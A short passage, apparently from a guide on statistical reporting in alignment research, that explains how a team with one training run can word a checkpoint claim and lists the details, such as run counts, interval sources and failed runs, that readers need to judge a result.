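A team with one training run can still make a checkpoint claim or show that a behaviour is possible. In the opening example, the team could write: "The model we fine-tuned gave misaligned answers 8 points less often than the baseline (95% interval 4 to 12, from variation across questions; one training run)." It should not state that the recipe reduces misalignment by 4 to 12 points.

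A few details would let readers judge most alignment results:

- the claim, and which facets it treats as random or fixed
- the numbers of data draws, training runs, questions, answers per question and judges, and which of them the conditions shared
- the sources of variation that the interval includes, with the method and the multiplier
- the result of every run, including failed runs and any seed used during development
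- how the team decided on the number of runs, and whether it did so before seeing results
- the estimated variance components, with their uncertainty, and the cost of a run and an answer

Few studies publish the last item, although other teams need it to plan their own.
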